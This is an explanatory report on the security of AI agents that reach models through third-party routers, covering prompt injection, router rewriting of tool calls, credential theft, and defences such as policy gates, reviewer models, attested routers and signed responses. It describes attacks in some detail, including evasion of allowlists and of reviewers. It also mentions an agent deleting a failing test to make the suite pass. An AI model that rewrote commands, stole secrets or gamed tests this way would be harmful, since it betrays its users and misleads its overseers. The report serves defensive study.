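# Security of AI agents that run code, manage cloud infrastructure and make payments through third-party services

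## What these agents do and which services they depend on

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, an agent can edit files, run programs, change the servers behind a website and pay bills. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists web browsers, code interpreters, file systems and payment APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another) among the privileged tools that agents use.

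Hardly any of this work happens on the user's computer. One company runs the model, another stores the code, a third rents out the servers and a fourth charges the card. There are often other services between them. An intermediary is a third-party service that an agent's requests, credentials, tools or payments pass through. Each intermediary can read, change or lose something that belongs to the user.

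Agents already account for most of the traffic at OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to more than 400 models through a single interface. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that 250 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) passed through it in the last full week of November 2026, up from 5.4 trillion in the first week of December 2025. Access keys with agent-like usage accounted for 79% of the tokens in November, up from 19% eleven months earlier. OpenRouter classifies keys by behaviour, such as how often a key is used to call tools and how quickly requests follow one another, so the figure includes agents under close supervision. OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market, but agent use is also growing at OpenAI. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's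 agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Growth was fastest outside the original audience of software developers, and many of the new users presumably cannot tell a safe command from a dangerous one.

### The agent loop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the loop that its coding agent, Claude Code, runs. The agent software first sends the model a request containing the user's instruction, standing instructions, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text, tool calls or both. A tool call is a structured message that names an action and its arguments, such as "run a command" and the command itself. The agent software, not the model, executes tool calls. It checks each call against the permissions the user has set, executes it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the model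 the next request. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

In Anthropic's worked example, the user asks the model to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first turn, the model requests a test run, which shows three failures. In the second, it requests the contents of the file and its tests. In the third, it edits the file and reruns the tests, which now pass. In the fourth, it sends the user a short message saying that the tests pass.

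The model only proposes tool calls and other software executes them, so a developer can put a check between the two. Claude Code lets the developer's own code inspect, change or block a tool call before it runs. If the call is blocked, the model receives the rejection as the call's result and usually tries something else or reports that it cannot continue. A person can also confirm each call, but Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that most users of coding agents run them in auto-approval, a mode in which tool calls run without confirmation. They take this claim from earlier work and did not measure it themselves.

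The conversation also grows with every turn, since the agent sends its earlier instructions, files and tool results back to the model each time. In October 2026 the average agentic request at OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a human request, and conversations averaged 112 turns. If an agent reads a settings file containing a password early on, it resends the password to the model with every later request until the software condenses the older part of the conversation.

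### One job for a small web shop

Suppose the owner of a small web shop asks an agent to fix a failing test, deploy the fix to the live site, and renew the shop's domain name for $12. The agent runs on the owner's laptop. It reaches its model through a router, an intermediary that forwards an agent's requests to one or more model providers and returns their answers.

To fix the test, the agent sends the instruction and the relevant code to the router. The router picks one of its own accounts with a model provider, attaches that account's key and passes the request on, so two outside companies handle the shop's code. The model returns tool calls, and the laptop executes them. If the fix needs a newer version of a code library, the agent downloads it from a package registry, a public store of such libraries. The download reveals little about the shop beyond which library was requested, but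 the downloaded code will run on the laptop with the owner's authority.

Deployment involves the company that stores the shop's code and the cloud provider that hosts the site and the customer database. The agent sends its command to the provider's control plane, the interface through which customers create, change and delete cloud resources. To do this it needs a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets its holder act on a system. The owner may keep the credential on the laptop or have given it to a deployment service that updates the site whenever new code arrives. That service can then change the live site even when the agent isn't running. The router carries the text of the deployment command and its output, including the credential if it appears in either.

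To renew the domain, the agent uses a tool server, which is a service that offers tools to agents. Agents often connect to these servers over a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The tool server receives the domain name, the length of the renewal and a token for the shop's account with the registrar, the company that sells domain names. The registrar asks a payment processor to charge $12. The processor has only the card details, the amount and the registrar's name, so it cannot check whether the owner asked for this domain or another one at the same price.

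Only the router and the model provider behind it handle material from all three parts of the job. Everyone else gets a fragment.

### Four positions for an intermediary

Routers, as OpenRouter put it in May 2026, "sit between agents and model providers". According to Fu and colleagues, developers accept this extra party because a router manages keys, cuts costs, switches between models and falls back on another provider when one fails. Some developers run the router software themselves. LiteLLM, the leading open-source router, has more than 240 million downloads on Docker Hub, a public store of packaged software. The number of installations must be far smaller, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

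Agents reach their tools through tool servers, add-ons and package registries. These services can influence an agent through the text its model reads or the code its machine runs. Chu describes how a malicious tool server can hide instructions in the text of a tool's description and extract private data, while the agent cannot tell the server from an honest one.

Other services, like the web shop's deployment service, matter because they hold credentials, even if they handle no messages between the agent and its model. An attacker who steals their stored tokens can act directly on every customer's systems, bypassing the agent's own safeguards.

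Services that move money occupy the last position. These are card issuers, payment processors, and the wallets agents use to pay in digital currency. They can lose or misdirect funds, but they are also well placed to refuse a payment, a protective role that routers seldom have.

One company can own several of the services an agent depends on. OpenRouter, a router that holds credentials for its accounts with model providers, announced in August 2026 that it was joining the payment company Stripe (OpenRouter, 2026). Stripe completed the purchase on 10 November, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026). OpenRouter, which said it had over 10 million developers and companies as users, told them that the product and their integrations would stay the same. A shop that routes its requests through OpenRouter and takes its payments through Stripe can no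 longer treat the two as independent, although common ownership does not by itself give one service access to the other's data.

### What encryption covers

All these connections normally use transport layer security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS encrypts data between two endpoints and lets them detect any changes made in transit. Someone who controls the café's wireless network, or a cable along the route, cannot read the web shop's code, and changing a command would break the connection.

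The endpoints of an encrypted connection must decrypt the data to use it, and a router is an endpoint. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the router ends the agent's TLS session and opens a second one to the model provider. The whole exchange is therefore readable inside the router, including prompts, tool results, any credentials they contain, and the tool calls the model returns. The router can copy a key or replace a command even when both encrypted connections are working correctly.

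A signature from the model provider on each answer would let the agent detect such a change. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found that no provider enforces a cryptographic check of this kind between the agent and the model, so the agent can't tell the provider's exact answer from a well-formed substitute. The same limit applies to tool servers and payment processors. Encryption prevents outsiders from reading or altering traffic to the registrar's tool server, but it doesn't control what that server does with the shop's token.

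### Four causes of harm

An intermediary may be malicious, meaning that its operator set it up or runs it to attack users. Liu and colleagues tested 428 routers and found that nine inserted malicious code into the answers.

Attackers can also take over an honest intermediary. Fu and colleagues report that in March 2026 someone released two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. These versions collected credentials and digital wallets. The web shop cannot tell a compromised router from a malicious one, but the precautions differ. Choosing a reputable supplier under contract helps against dishonest operators but less against break-ins, because attackers gain most by breaking into services that many people trust.

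Hostile content can do damage even if every company on the path is honest. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a web page, document or tool output to get an agent that reads it to follow the attacker's instructions. A language model receives the owner's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts the model should obey. For example, an attacker could add a sentence to the notes for the web shop's new library version, instructing any agent that reads them to send the shop's settings file to an outside address. The attacker has no access to the shop, but the agent does and could send the file.

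Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a program that is led to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In the textbook case, a compiler, which turns source code into runnable software, has permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrites it. Chu's survey of 116 papers traces all the attacks on agents' tool use to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", which is a similar idea. Chu sorted the papers alone, which is a reason for some caution about "all", but the diagnosis fits the library example well.

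The remaining cause is the model's own mistakes, which require no attacker. A model may delete a failing test to make the test suite pass, deploy to the wrong account, or renew a domain for ten years instead of one. In their research on routers, Xie and colleagues assume an honest provider and an honest model, and exclude harmful tool calls that the model produces by itself. A router that passed every test in their paper would therefore still relay the model's mistakes.

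The four causes call for different remedies. A provider's signature on each answer would expose a router that rewrote a command, but the signature would also be valid on a command that came from prompt injection or a mistake. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages does not stop a router from altering the tool call afterwards. Chu argues more generally that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. Limits on what an agent may do (the principle of least privilege) do not detect any of the four causes, but they reduce the possible loss from all of them. If the shop's payment credential allows only $12 to be paid to one registrar, the size of the loss depends little on which cause was responsible.

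### How code, cloud and payments differ

The damage from any of these causes depends on what the agent has permission to do. A coding agent's tools run on the developer's machine, and Xie and colleagues point out that each tool call runs with the developer's permissions. Anthropic says Claude Code can do anything the user can do from the command line. An agent with cloud or payment credentials can cause other kinds of harm, which other people are able to notice.

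| | Code execution | Cloud management | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of damage | Files, saved keys and programs on the machine, and any system those keys open | Everything within the credential's scope, up to the live site and the customer database | The balance or spending limit behind the card or wallet |
| Reversibility | Version control restores edited files; nobody can recall a copied secret, only replace it | Settings are easy to restore; deleted data comes back only from a backup the agent could not delete | A cardholder can dispute a charge; transfers of digital currency usually offer no such route |
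| Speed | Seconds | Seconds to give the order; running costs then mount by the hour | Seconds to approve, sometimes days to settle |
| Who can notice in time | The developer, if reading the commands; a reviewer, if one sees the code before release | The owner, through alerts and logs; customers, once the site fails | The processor or card issuer before payment; the owner, through alerts or a statement |

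The three tasks differ least in speed. The median gap between an agentic key's requests at OpenRouter was 8.5 seconds in October 2026, and four in five requests used a tool. An owner who steps away for ten minutes could return to about seventy more requests. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, observe that accountability in such systems no longer rests on a single click or moment of authorisation. The same is true of detection. The shop owner approved the job once, at the start, and nothing later naturally prompts a second look.

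Payments have the clearest upper limit, and an outside company checks each one, though they may well worry the owner most. Code execution has neither safeguard and can also lead to the other two kinds of harm. If the laptop that runs the tests also stores the cloud credential and is logged in to the registrar, a single bad command there can reach the live site and the card.

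## How a model router can read and change an agent's commands

That bad command could also come from a model router. If the web shop's agent uses one, every tool call passes through it, and the laptop runs whatever the router delivers.

A developer adds a router by replacing the model provider's address with the router's and entering a key issued by the router, without changing the agent itself. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter and found 25 interactive agents and similar programs where a custom address would make sense. Of these, 23 accepted a custom address or the user's own key. Applications that already work with OpenRouter are more likely than others to allow this, so the share among all agents is probably lower. Still, Claude Code and Cursor, two of the most popular coding agents, allow it.

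### Why developers use routers

A single key and automatic fallback attract users to routers, but price and geography matter more in the resale market. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists lower prices, easier payment and access to models that are unavailable in the user's region as attractions. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a Chinese reseller's package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. The ten cheapest resellers on Lenhard's list have median discounts of between 94% and 98%. A reseller that paid the official price would lose money on every request, so these resellers presumably get their accounts some other way. Lenhard, a software engineer, came across the market while tracing the abuse of free credits at a router company.

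Resold access also reaches researchers, who might be expected to check their suppliers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found the addresses of 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to commercial models, in 187 research papers. Eleven of the 17 ran on open-source router software, mainly One API and its offshoot New API. Anyone with a server and a few provider accounts can install such software and start selling access.

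### Plain text between two encrypted connections

The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a separate one to the provider. The router can therefore read the whole exchange in plain text, including the agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions. It also checks the shop's key, chooses a provider account and counts the tokens for billing.

Luo and colleagues point out that users agree to let the router read their traffic, which it must do to forward it, but not to let it change what their agent executes. Without a signature from the provider, the agent software can't enforce that limit.

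Legitimate routers also change traffic. Wu and colleagues note that a router may convert messages from one provider's format to another's, answer a repeated question with a stored response, or switch to a fallback model that the user has accepted. A difference between what the provider sent and what the agent received therefore does not prove an attack, which makes tampering harder to recognise.

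Routers can also be chained. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full text of the study by Liu and colleagues, recounts one of the study's examples. A developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, which sends its traffic through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. Every party in this chain can read and change the whole exchange, but the developer can see only the reseller.

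A single dishonest router anywhere in the chain can change an agent's commands. If the aggregator changes a tool call, the reseller passes it on in good faith because it has no original to compare it with. The developer may eventually notice the damage but cannot tell from the response which company caused it. Checking a router's reputation therefore protects the web shop only as far as that router is careful about its own suppliers.

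### Payload injection and secret collection

Payload injection is the rewriting of a tool call after the model has produced it and before the agent executes it. Suppose the model asks the web shop's laptop to run the tests, and a router swaps the command for a harmless one that prints a word:

```
Sent by the model:        run_command("npm test")
Delivered by the router:  run_command("echo hello")
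```

Both lines are valid because the tool exists and its argument is text, as the agent software expects. The laptop prints "hello", and the tests never run. An attacker would put a harmful command in the second line, and the laptop would run that too, with the owner's authority.

In secret collection, which Liu and colleagues call secret exfiltration, the router copies credentials from the traffic. It delivers every message unchanged and the agent works normally, so the owner sees no sign of the theft. An agent that has read a password resends it with every later request, which gives the router many chances to copy it. Someone can also use a stolen credential, such as the shop's cloud key, from another computer weeks after the session ends, without involving the agent.

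An injected command leaves a trace on the laptop that a careful owner could find. When a router collects secrets, the theft shows up only if someone uses them, so researchers have to measure it by planting credentials and waiting to see whether anyone uses them.

### What Liu and colleagues found in 428 routers

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops. They also collected 400 free routers from public communities.

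According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, each test had four stages. The researchers registered an account and obtained a key. They then connected a coding agent to the router and gave it a random selection of tasks, some written for the study and some from TerminalBench 2.0, a public set of command-line exercises. These tasks produce the kinds of tool calls an attacker would want to change, such as shell commands, package installations and file edits. The agent ran in a sandbox (an isolated environment) that executed every tool call the router returned and monitored for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. Finally, a separate AI agent classified each suspicious run as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

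The researchers used strict criteria for calling a router malicious. To count as injection, the router had to turn a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled, so unusual formatting or an added comment was not enough. To detect secret collection, the researchers let their own cloud credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS) pass through the routers, and counted a router only if somebody later used one of them. They also planted the private key to a wallet holding a small amount of Ethereum, a digital currency.

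| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The router put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Somebody used planted AWS credentials that had passed through the router | 0 | 17 |
| Somebody emptied the planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

The stolen Ethereum was worth less than $50. Two of the free routers hid their behaviour from short tests.

These counts are minimums, because the tests miss routers that hide their malicious behavior well enough and thieves who copy an AWS credential but never use it. The use of a planted credential also doesn't prove that the tested router's operator stole it. The thief could be further along the chain, though the user's loss would be the same.

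None of the 28 paid routers in the table led to stolen credentials, but the sample is too small to show that paying for a router keeps credentials safe. If paid routers led to stolen credentials as often as free ones, a sample of 28 would still contain no such case about three times in ten. One paid router injected code, which shows that a paying customer can get a malicious router, but one case is too few to compare injection rates.

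### A leaked key and a set of decoys

Liu and colleagues ran two further experiments to see how users of apparently honest routers can be exposed. In one, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in places where people share access to models. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, these were Chinese forums and groups on the messaging services WeChat and Telegram. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens and run more than seven Codex sessions. The traffic in at least one session contained several credentials. The researchers could not always tell from the provider's logs whether a router operator, someone deeper in a chain or an unrelated person had picked up the key. Whoever had picked it up, people working through the key exposed their code and secrets to its owner, whom they had never heard of.

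In the other experiment, the researchers set up deliberately insecure routers on 20 domain names and 20 internet addresses. Outsiders made more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Much of this was probably automated scanning, which any exposed server attracts. But the decoy routers then became part of working router chains, and other people's agents began sending real work through them.

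About 2 billion tokens passed through the decoys. The traffic contained 99 different credentials and came from 440 Codex sessions on 398 projects or machines. The researchers could have injected commands into all 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the agent was in auto-approval mode and would have run a changed command without asking anyone. The researchers kept only summary data and scrambled fingerprints of what they saw, but a criminal running the same servers would have had access to everything.

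The 91% figure supports the claim by Fu and colleagues that most users of coding agents choose auto-approval, though people who buy cheap resold access may well be less cautious than others. The experiment is stronger evidence about chains of routers. As far as anyone can tell, none of these users had chosen the decoys, and they had no way to see from their own router that it had started using them.

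### How far these results apply

Nine in 428 is about 2%, but a typical developer's chance of using a malicious router may be different, because Liu and colleagues studied the resale market. Two open-source templates, sub2api and new-api, account for most of their free routers, and most of the sample comes from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. They did not test enterprise or invitation-only services, and they mention OpenRouter and LiteLLM only as background. They also counted routers rather than users, so a free router with three users counts as much as one with thousands. If the web shop uses a large commercial router, the study shows what that router could do but provides very little evidence of how likely an attack is.

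Wu and colleagues examined a different part of the market in a study published in November 2026. They tested 20 routers that accept individual customers, have an English-language interface and take credit cards or PayPal. They sent each router ordinary requests for code and installation advice, addressed to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and screened 3,332 answers over two rounds. They found no confirmed cases of injection.

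This result doesn't contradict the earlier study. If 2% of routers inject code, a sample of 20 will include none that do about two-thirds of the time. The requests were also single questions without secrets, and the researchers didn't execute any of the commands they received. An attacker who waits for a credential or a long agent session would have had no reason to act. The result is mildly reassuring about the more reputable routers, but it doesn't show that the 20 tested are safe to use with an agent.

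Wu and colleagues did find that four routers returned tool calls in answer to requests that had explicitly switched tools off. The 30 calls, 24 of them from one router, named a tool that did nothing. The official services returned no such calls. The cause could be the router, the model behind it or a faulty conversion between formats, and the calls had stopped by the second round of tests 11 to 18 days later. But an agent that relied on the "no tools" setting and executed whatever came back would have run a tool despite that setting.

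Five routers also reported far more input than the researchers had sent. For one question that the official service counted as 36 tokens, three of the routers reported more than 4,400. The routers may have been adding hidden instructions to each request, but false accounting would look the same. The researchers could compare the reported usage with the account balance at one of the five, and it had charged for the extra tokens.

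A router also controls which model writes the commands. Seven of the ten cheaper routers gave answers that differed measurably from those of the official models, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few routers, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). A difference also doesn't prove that a router substituted a cheaper model, because added instructions can have the same effect. One router that charged full price passed the first round, but in the second it sometimes answered as if the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. Wu and colleagues think some of its traffic may have gone to an older model. For the web shop, this could mean that a weaker model handles the deployment and makes more mistakes, even if nobody intended an attack.

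### Routers that developers run themselves

A company can avoid the outside operator by running router software on its own servers. Everything still passes through the router in plain text, and the company now has to protect it. The router is a valuable target because it stores the keys to every model provider the company uses. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders exploited LiteLLM routers, harvested credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

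Flaws in router software can let ordinary users steal a company's credentials. In August 2026, LiteLLM's developers disclosed that anyone with a valid key to a LiteLLM router could make it send its own provider credentials to an address of their choice. A junior employee or contractor with limited access could have obtained the company's main keys this way. The developers had released fixes earlier that month. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, this was one of eleven LiteLLM flaws that a public database of Python vulnerabilities listed on 1 October. None of the eleven is listed as affecting version 1.97.0 or later. Upgrading does not make a leaked key safe, so a company that ran an affected version should also replace its provider keys if it cannot vouch for everyone who had access.

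### What coding agents do with a changed command

The field studies show that some routers change commands, but not whether popular agents would execute them. Liu and colleagues partly tested this by using their own router to send changed tool calls to four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex. The programs accepted the format of at least 99.6% of the calls as valid, though a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have blocked them.

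Fu and colleagues wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand and tracked them through to execution. They wrote 100 each for running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and adding compromised software packages. Most were shell commands, and the rest created or edited files. The researchers placed an experimental router between the models and four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The agents worked on three real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a public collection of programming tasks.

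A language model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so the effect of an injection would be hard to tell from ordinary variation. Fu and colleagues therefore recorded a normal run of each task, then replayed the model's answers to the agent, changing the answer at one randomly chosen turn. They tried four ways of inserting the malicious call, ranging from crude to hard to spot. They inserted each of the 400 calls into each of the three tasks, giving 1,200 runs for every combination of agent and insertion method.

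None of the four agents blocked any injected calls in the first tests, which is unsurprising because each agent was in its most permissive mode. The researchers then tried more cautious settings. Some restricted the agent to planning, and others had an AI reviewer check its actions. The agents still blocked no injected calls in any of the ten configurations tested.

Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to let the agent read files but not change anything. It failed because it enforces this through an instruction to the model. The model followed the instruction, but the agent software executed the malicious call, which came from the router.

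The built-in reviewers had a different weakness. Before executing a tool call, the agent software describes the call to a reviewer, which is itself a language model, and asks whether it is safe. In these tests, both the question and the answer passed through the same router as everything else. A router that can rewrite a command can also rewrite the question or change a "no" to a "yes". The results don't show whether the reviewers approved the calls or the router's position undermined their verdicts. The route probably matters, because separate reviewers did block some of the injected calls when Fu and colleagues connected them directly to the model provider.

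An owner who judges the agent by whether the tests pass would probably have missed the damage. In a further test with Claude Code and the crudest method, the share of tasks that the agent completed fell by about one percentage point with two of the models and about seven with the other two. Runs grew by at most about two turns. In one example, the agent was fixing a false warning in SQLFluff, a program that checks database code. On the fourth turn, it received an unrelated command to download a script from an outside server and run it. The agent executed the command without triggering a review, and the record of the session still looked like a plausible attempt at a repair.

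Fu and colleagues used only three bug reports and ran each combination once. They also wrote the malicious calls themselves, so the mix may not resemble what criminals use. These limitations do little to weaken the main result. The agents differed in design and the models came from three companies, yet no configuration blocked any of the 1,200 calls. The agents could not check where a tool call came from, and using a different model would not change that.

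The important gap in Fu and colleagues' study is human approval. They left out Claude Code's default mode, which asks a person before taking certain actions, because they wanted to study automated behaviour. Their zero therefore doesn't measure how often a developer would stop an injected call. Someone fixing a false warning might well refuse to download a script from an unknown server. But the approval prompt shows the command as the router delivered it, beside an explanation that came through the same router.

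## How a client can check a command that passed through a router

The owner of the web shop could have software check the commands instead of reading each one. Software running on the laptop alone can judge whether a delivered command looks dangerous, but it needs evidence from the router or the model provider to tell whether the model wrote it.

Testing the router beforehand doesn't help much either. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes the two routers in the study by Liu and colleagues that hid their behaviour. One injected code only after the first 50 requests. The other did so only when the agent was in auto-approval mode and working on a project in the programming languages Rust or Go. Both would have passed a short trial on the web shop's code.

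### Blocking commands by rule

A policy gate is a fixed rule check, outside the model, that allows or blocks a tool call before the agent executes it. The gate that Liu and colleagues tested blocks shell commands that download from any internet domain missing from one list or install any package missing from another. Checking domains alone would not be enough, because a router can change a package's name by a letter or two so that the laptop installs a malicious package from the usual, trusted registry.

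The researchers ran the gate on 1,000 harmless commands and 1,000 injected ones, half of which substituted a package. It blocked all the injected commands and 1.0% of the harmless ones, which were downloads from mirror sites missing from the list. It blocked none of the commands from a simulated attacker who knew the rules. Such an attacker can put the harmful file on a permitted domain, or use an ordinary-looking command to run a script already on the machine. Most developers have to permit at least one large code-hosting site, where anyone can upload files.

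A gate should also fail closed, meaning that it blocks any action it cannot finish checking. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* points out that a gate that a developer adds to Claude Code does not do this by default. If the gate crashes or takes too long, the call goes on to the normal permission process, and in auto-approval mode it then runs. A mistyped file path in the settings turns the gate off without warning. The developer therefore has to write the gate to refuse anything it cannot interpret, and then test it on a command it should block.

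Fu and colleagues got much worse results from a similar gate, which they called an allowlist. They used two measures:

```
defence success rate = malicious calls blocked / malicious calls injected
wrong-block ratio    = harmless calls blocked / all calls blocked
```

In one test, the router replaced the model's whole answer with a malicious tool call, the crudest of the four insertion methods. The allowlist blocked 419 of the 1,200 malicious calls, a defence success rate of 34.9%. It also blocked 231 harmless calls, so 35.5% of its 650 blocks were wrong. This wrong-block ratio doesn't show how much of the agent's normal work the allowlist stopped. The false-positive rate would show that, by dividing the 231 by all the harmless calls that the allowlist checked, probably thousands over 1,200 runs.

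The table shows the range across the four insertion methods, both for the allowlist and for four language models that Fu and colleagues used as reviewers.

| Check | Malicious calls blocked | Harmless calls as a share of all blocked calls |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of domains and packages | 31–44% | 30–44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as reviewer | 40–64% | 21–26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash as reviewer | 39–62% | 9–14% |
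| Kimi-2.7 Code as reviewer | 40–50% | 41–53% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus as reviewer | 51–64% | 15–20% |

The gap between 100% and 31–44% comes mostly from the choice of attacks. Liu and colleagues injected only downloads and package installations, which are what their gate checks for. Of the 400 malicious calls that Fu and colleagues wrote, many contain neither a domain nor a package name, and 123 create or edit a file instead of running a command. An allowlist that stopped every shell command but no file changes would have scored 69%. The actual allowlist scored about half that, so it must have let through many harmful shell commands too.

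Luo and colleagues had Claude Code fix a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The model's code made text from untrusted sources safe before displaying it on a page. Their experimental router changed one line to remove this protection, which would let an attacker run code in visitors' browsers. With each of the five models they tried, Claude Code applied the edit and every unit test passed. A rule-based gate in the same study flagged none of the coding changes, because each was valid, plausible code.

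### Reviewers, anomaly screening and logs

A language model can assess what a command would do, unlike a list of domains. Fu and colleagues gave each of their directly connected reviewer models a summary of the task, the recent tool calls and the pending call. The reviewers blocked 50–64% of malicious calls that arrived alone, without an explanation, but only 39–52% of those sent using the other three attack methods. With two of those three methods, Kimi blocked more harmless calls than malicious ones. The reviewers never saw edits to existing files, so they could not block the 49 malicious calls of that type.

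Connecting a reviewer directly makes most sense when the agent's own model is available only through a router. Otherwise, the developer could often connect the agent directly too, which would remove the problem the reviewer is meant to catch.

Anomaly screening scores each tool call by how unusual it looks, for example because its arguments contain risky shell patterns or long random-looking strings. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it flagged 89.0% of plain injections but only 50.0% of package substitutions, and it also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. At that rate, an average agent conversation at OpenRouter, with about 90 tool calls, would set off about six false alarms, and people tend to stop reading alarms that are false so often. When the researchers set the threshold to allow only 1% false alarms, screening caught 43.5% of plain injections and almost no package substitutions. Luo and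 colleagues had even less success detecting changed code. With up to 5% false alarms allowed, their best detector found 30% of the changes in a set of programming exercises and 9% of those in Django.

A local log records traffic but doesn't block any of it. The version that Liu and colleagues tested stores each request and response, the router's address, details of the encrypted connection and a hash of the response, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the response changes. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes. If the shop owner later learns that the router was malicious, they can use the log to find which sessions went through it and which credentials to replace. The log should leave out the credentials, because an attacker could steal them from it.

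### Attested routers

An attested router gives the client evidence of which program is handling its traffic. Xie and colleagues built one called AEGIS and described it in June 2026. It depends on a hardware enclave, an isolated area of a computer with memory that even the computer's owner cannot read or change. The hardware computes a measurement, which is a hash of the program loaded into the enclave, and signs a statement containing it. Anyone can check the signature with the hardware maker's public key.

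A measurement is useful only to someone who knows what the measured program does. The AEGIS operator therefore publishes the source code and build instructions, and records the release in a public log that nobody can alter without detection. The client, or a coding agent working for the client, reads the code, builds it and stores the resulting measurement.

A small program on the user's machine then checks the enclave at the start of each session. It sends the enclave a random number, and the enclave returns a signed statement containing its measurement, that number and a fingerprint of the connection's encryption certificate. The program sends the agent's request only if all three match.

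Inside the enclave, the request goes unchanged to a provider on a fixed list, and the answer comes back unchanged. The router's operator still chooses the provider account and bills for the tokens, but sees only encrypted traffic and usage figures. Some companies already offer attested routers, but Xie and colleagues note that clients of these routers can check the enclave only after sending it their data. A fake enclave would therefore receive the shop's password before the client could detect it.

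The part of AEGIS that handles plain text has 851 lines of code. By a broader count, it has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source router. To test whether code this small is easy to audit, the researchers planted ten security flaws in a cut-down version. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Someone who wanted to hide a flaw would presumably hide it better than the researchers did, but the result is encouraging for users who could never review the code themselves.

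AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, 2.0 of which come from the enclave and the check. The delay reaches 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request, which is larger than most agents send. A model call takes about a second or more, so few users would notice the delay.

These guarantees require an honest provider and model, sound enclave hardware, and an audit that caught any deliberate flaw. Researchers have broken other enclaves by measuring their timing or memory use. The operator can still refuse service, and can see the size and timing of each encrypted message, which can reveal some of the text in a streamed answer. AEGIS covers only one step of a chain, so if it forwards requests to an ordinary router, that router reads everything.

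Operators also have to adopt AEGIS, which lacks some features that customers want. For example, it does not convert between providers' formats, because the enclave passes everything on unchanged. An operator who makes money by injecting code or selling credentials would not install it. Honest operators would benefit because they could prove that they cannot read or change their customers' traffic.

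### Answers signed by the provider

The provider could use a digital signature to prove what its model wrote, whichever routers carried the answer. It would sign the answer with a private key that only it holds, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. Email already uses signatures this way under a standard called DKIM, which lets a sending domain sign its messages so that the recipient can detect changes made along the route.

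Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign the model's name, the tool's name and arguments, the reason the model stopped, and a one-time number chosen by the client. Without that number, a router could save yesterday's genuine "deploy" command and deliver it again today with a valid signature. The client can detect the repeated command because its number doesn't match the one chosen for today's request.

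The signature should also cover the request. Otherwise a router could add an instruction to the shop's request, and the provider would correctly sign the model's answer to the altered version. Luo and colleagues built a working scheme that prevents this. For each answer, it signs a record with four parts:

```
(session, turn, hash(request), hash(tool calls + stop reason))
```

The session and turn numbers serve the same purpose as the one-time number. A small program on the user's machine recomputes the two hashes from the request it sent and the tool calls it received, then compares them with the signed record. If the router has replaced `npm test` with `echo hello`, the second hash doesn't match and the program rejects the answer before the agent executes anything. The router cannot sign a new record because it doesn't have the private key.

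Honest routers often reorder fields or change the spacing, which would break a signature on the exact text of the answer. Luo and colleagues therefore put the tool calls into a standard form before hashing them. In tests, their scheme rejected every changed answer and none of the 694 unchanged ones, and added 2.97 milliseconds per call. The researchers ran the signing software themselves instead of having a provider run it. They didn't test routers that convert answers from one provider's format to another's. Such conversion is common and could make legitimate answers fail the check.

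A router could delete the signature, so the client must know in advance that the provider signs its answers and must treat a missing signature as a failure. The client must also get the public key from somewhere the router does not control, such as the provider's website.

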